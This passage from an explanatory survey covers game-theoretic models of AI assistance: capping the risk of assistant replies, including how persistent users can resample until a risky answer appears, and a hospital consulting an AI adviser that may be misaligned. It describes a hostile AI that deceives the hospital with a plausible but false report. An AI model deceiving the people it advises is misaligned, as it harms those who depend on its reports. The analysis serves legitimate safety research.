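When the game is not zero-sum, a well-informed assistant that wants to help the defender can lower the defender's average payoff. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without more information, the attacker chooses a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An assistant that can prove a defender is strong will do so, because the proof deters the attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker then takes silence to mean weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The assistant could prevent this by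 committing in advance to say nothing, but without that commitment it would have a reason to reveal a strong defender's strength.

Even private advice can hurt the defender. In another of their examples, the attacker expects the defender to use the advice and changes tactics, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. But in a zero-sum game, private advice cannot lower the defender's maxmin value, because the defender can always ignore it.

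Mattsson and colleagues give no general measure of the trade-off between helping defenders and helping attackers. Theorem 2 rules out a combination of extremes, but it does not quantify how much harm the assistant could prevent by being slightly less helpful. In the examples with information, having to advise in public removes anywhere from none to all of the benefit of the advice.

The theorem need not apply if the assistant can learn something about its users. Developers already restrict some advanced models to approved organisations, and an assistant could ask questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. But attackers may imitate honest users, so such checks work only if the assistant can verify the answers or if imitation is more trouble than the advice is worth. Mattsson and colleagues note that even knowing the overall share of attackers would provide some of the missing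 information. Unlike a maxmin policy, an expected-payoff policy uses this share.

### Capping the risk of a reply

An assistant can often give a careful answer instead of a full answer or a refusal. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, describe a method for choosing among several candidate replies. It scores how much more helpful and how much riskier each candidate is than a refusal. It then finds the mixture with the highest average helpfulness whose average extra risk is within a cap *T*. With *πᵢ* as the probability of reply *i*, *Mᵢ* as its added helpfulness and *Δᵢ* as its extra risk, the problem is to

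- maximise Σᵢ *πᵢMᵢ*
- subject to Σᵢ *πᵢΔᵢ* ≤ *T*.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive this linear program from a zero-sum game in which a chance event represents the user's unknown intent. With probability 1/(*β* + 1), the game rewards only helpfulness, and with probability *β*/(*β* + 1), it penalises risk above the cap. They set *β* = 10 in most of their experiments, which gives the second case a weight of 10/11. That weight reflects a chosen level of caution, not an estimate of how many users are malicious. If *β* is large enough, the cap becomes strict.

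Here is an example with invented scores and a cap of 2:

| Reply | Added helpfulness | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 4 |
| Careful answer | 4 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The best mixture gives the full answer one time in three and the careful answer otherwise. Its average risk is exactly 2 and its average helpfulness is 6. A rule that rejected every reply with a risk above 2 would always choose the careful answer, which has a helpfulness of 4.

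The cap limits only average risk, so an opposed user can keep asking until the full answer comes up. Five independent tries would succeed 87 per cent of the time. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also suggest always giving the most probable reply when a developer needs consistent results, but this can break the cap. With a cap of 3, the best mixture gives the full answer two-thirds of the time, so an assistant following this rule would always give it, at a risk of 4.

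The scale of the scores also matters. In the basic version, the risk score is the *logarithm* of the probability that the language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a reply is potentially harmful. Suppose it assigns 1 per cent to a refusal, 90 per cent to one reply and 0.01 per cent to another. Relative to the refusal, the two replies have extra risks of about 4.5 and −4.6, so an even mixture of them satisfies a cap of zero even though the model's average probability of harm for the mixture is 45 per cent.

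Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if no risk score is wrong by more than *ε*, running the method with the cap lowered by 2*ε* keeps the true average risk within the original cap. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the scores of both the reply and the refusal. But against an opposed user, the developer would need a value of *ε* that holds even for prompts written to mislead the scorer.

The method had the best or joint-best score in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions with 16 candidate replies each, it reduced Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful replies to 5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the best alternative. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 42 per cent, worse than every alternative, which Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute to the model's poor risk scores. When a separate safety classifier scored the replies, the method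 chose safe ones for 419 of the 440 instructions, compared with 338 for the best rule that rejected replies above a fixed risk. These results are evidence that the method chooses well from a given set of replies, but they do not measure how well it works against users who adapt their requests to it.

### When the adviser may be opposed

In the examples so far, the assistant does not know whether to trust the user. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which a person does not know whether to trust an AI adviser. A hospital must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows what fraction of patients need treatment and chooses which facts about the patients to give the AI. The AI then reports how these facts relate to the need for treatment,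 and the hospital acts on the report. The AI may be aligned with the hospital or fully opposed to it.

The hospital can reject reports that contradict what it already knows, but a hostile AI can still mislead it. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and some attribute identifies exactly these patients. A hostile AI can report that none of them need treatment, but that two-thirds of the other 60 per cent do. This report matches the overall rate of 40 per cent, so the hospital treats the 60 per cent, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

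If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hospital can limit the harm by giving the AI only an attribute that picks out a small fraction *q* of patients, no larger than the fraction who need treatment. The AI can then influence the treatment of only those patients, so the payoff is *q* at best and −*q* at worst. A hospital that gives weight *α* to the worst case values this at

(1 − *α*)*q* − *αq* = (1 − 2*α*)*q*.

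One can interpret *α* as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The hospital should make *q* as large as is useful when *α* is below 1/2, and give the AI no information when *α* is above 1/2. This resembles the assistant's choice between answering and refusing, although the assistant's threshold is 1 in 11 because a harmful answer does much more harm than a useful one does good. A hospital that considered only the worst case would never consult the AI, even if the AI were almost certainly aligned.

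When between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, a partial measure can be best. With 40 per cent in need, the hospital's options are:

| Information given to the AI | Worst case | Best case | Best option when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute that may identify everyone in need | −0.6 | 0.4 | *α* < 1/3 |
| Attribute that picks out just under 20% of patients | about −0.2 | about 0.2 | 1/3 < *α* < 1/2 |
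| None | 0 | 0 | *α* > 1/2 |

The worst case also assumes that the attribute is as useful as possible for deception, and the best case assumes that it is as useful as possible for treatment. Interpreting *α* simply as the probability of misalignment therefore assumes that the facts about the attribute are as favorable as possible when the AI is aligned and as unfavorable as possible when it is not.

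The hospital can trust the AI in more situations if it can choose attributes that limit how wrong a report could be. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and the hospital can choose upper and lower limits on how strongly the attribute predicts need. It should give the AI a fully informative attribute if *α* is below 0.35 and no information if *α* is above about 0.71. In between, it should choose an attribute that could prove that some patients need treatment but could not prove that any patient doesn't need it. The hospital may then benefit from consulting an AI that is more likely than not to be hostile.
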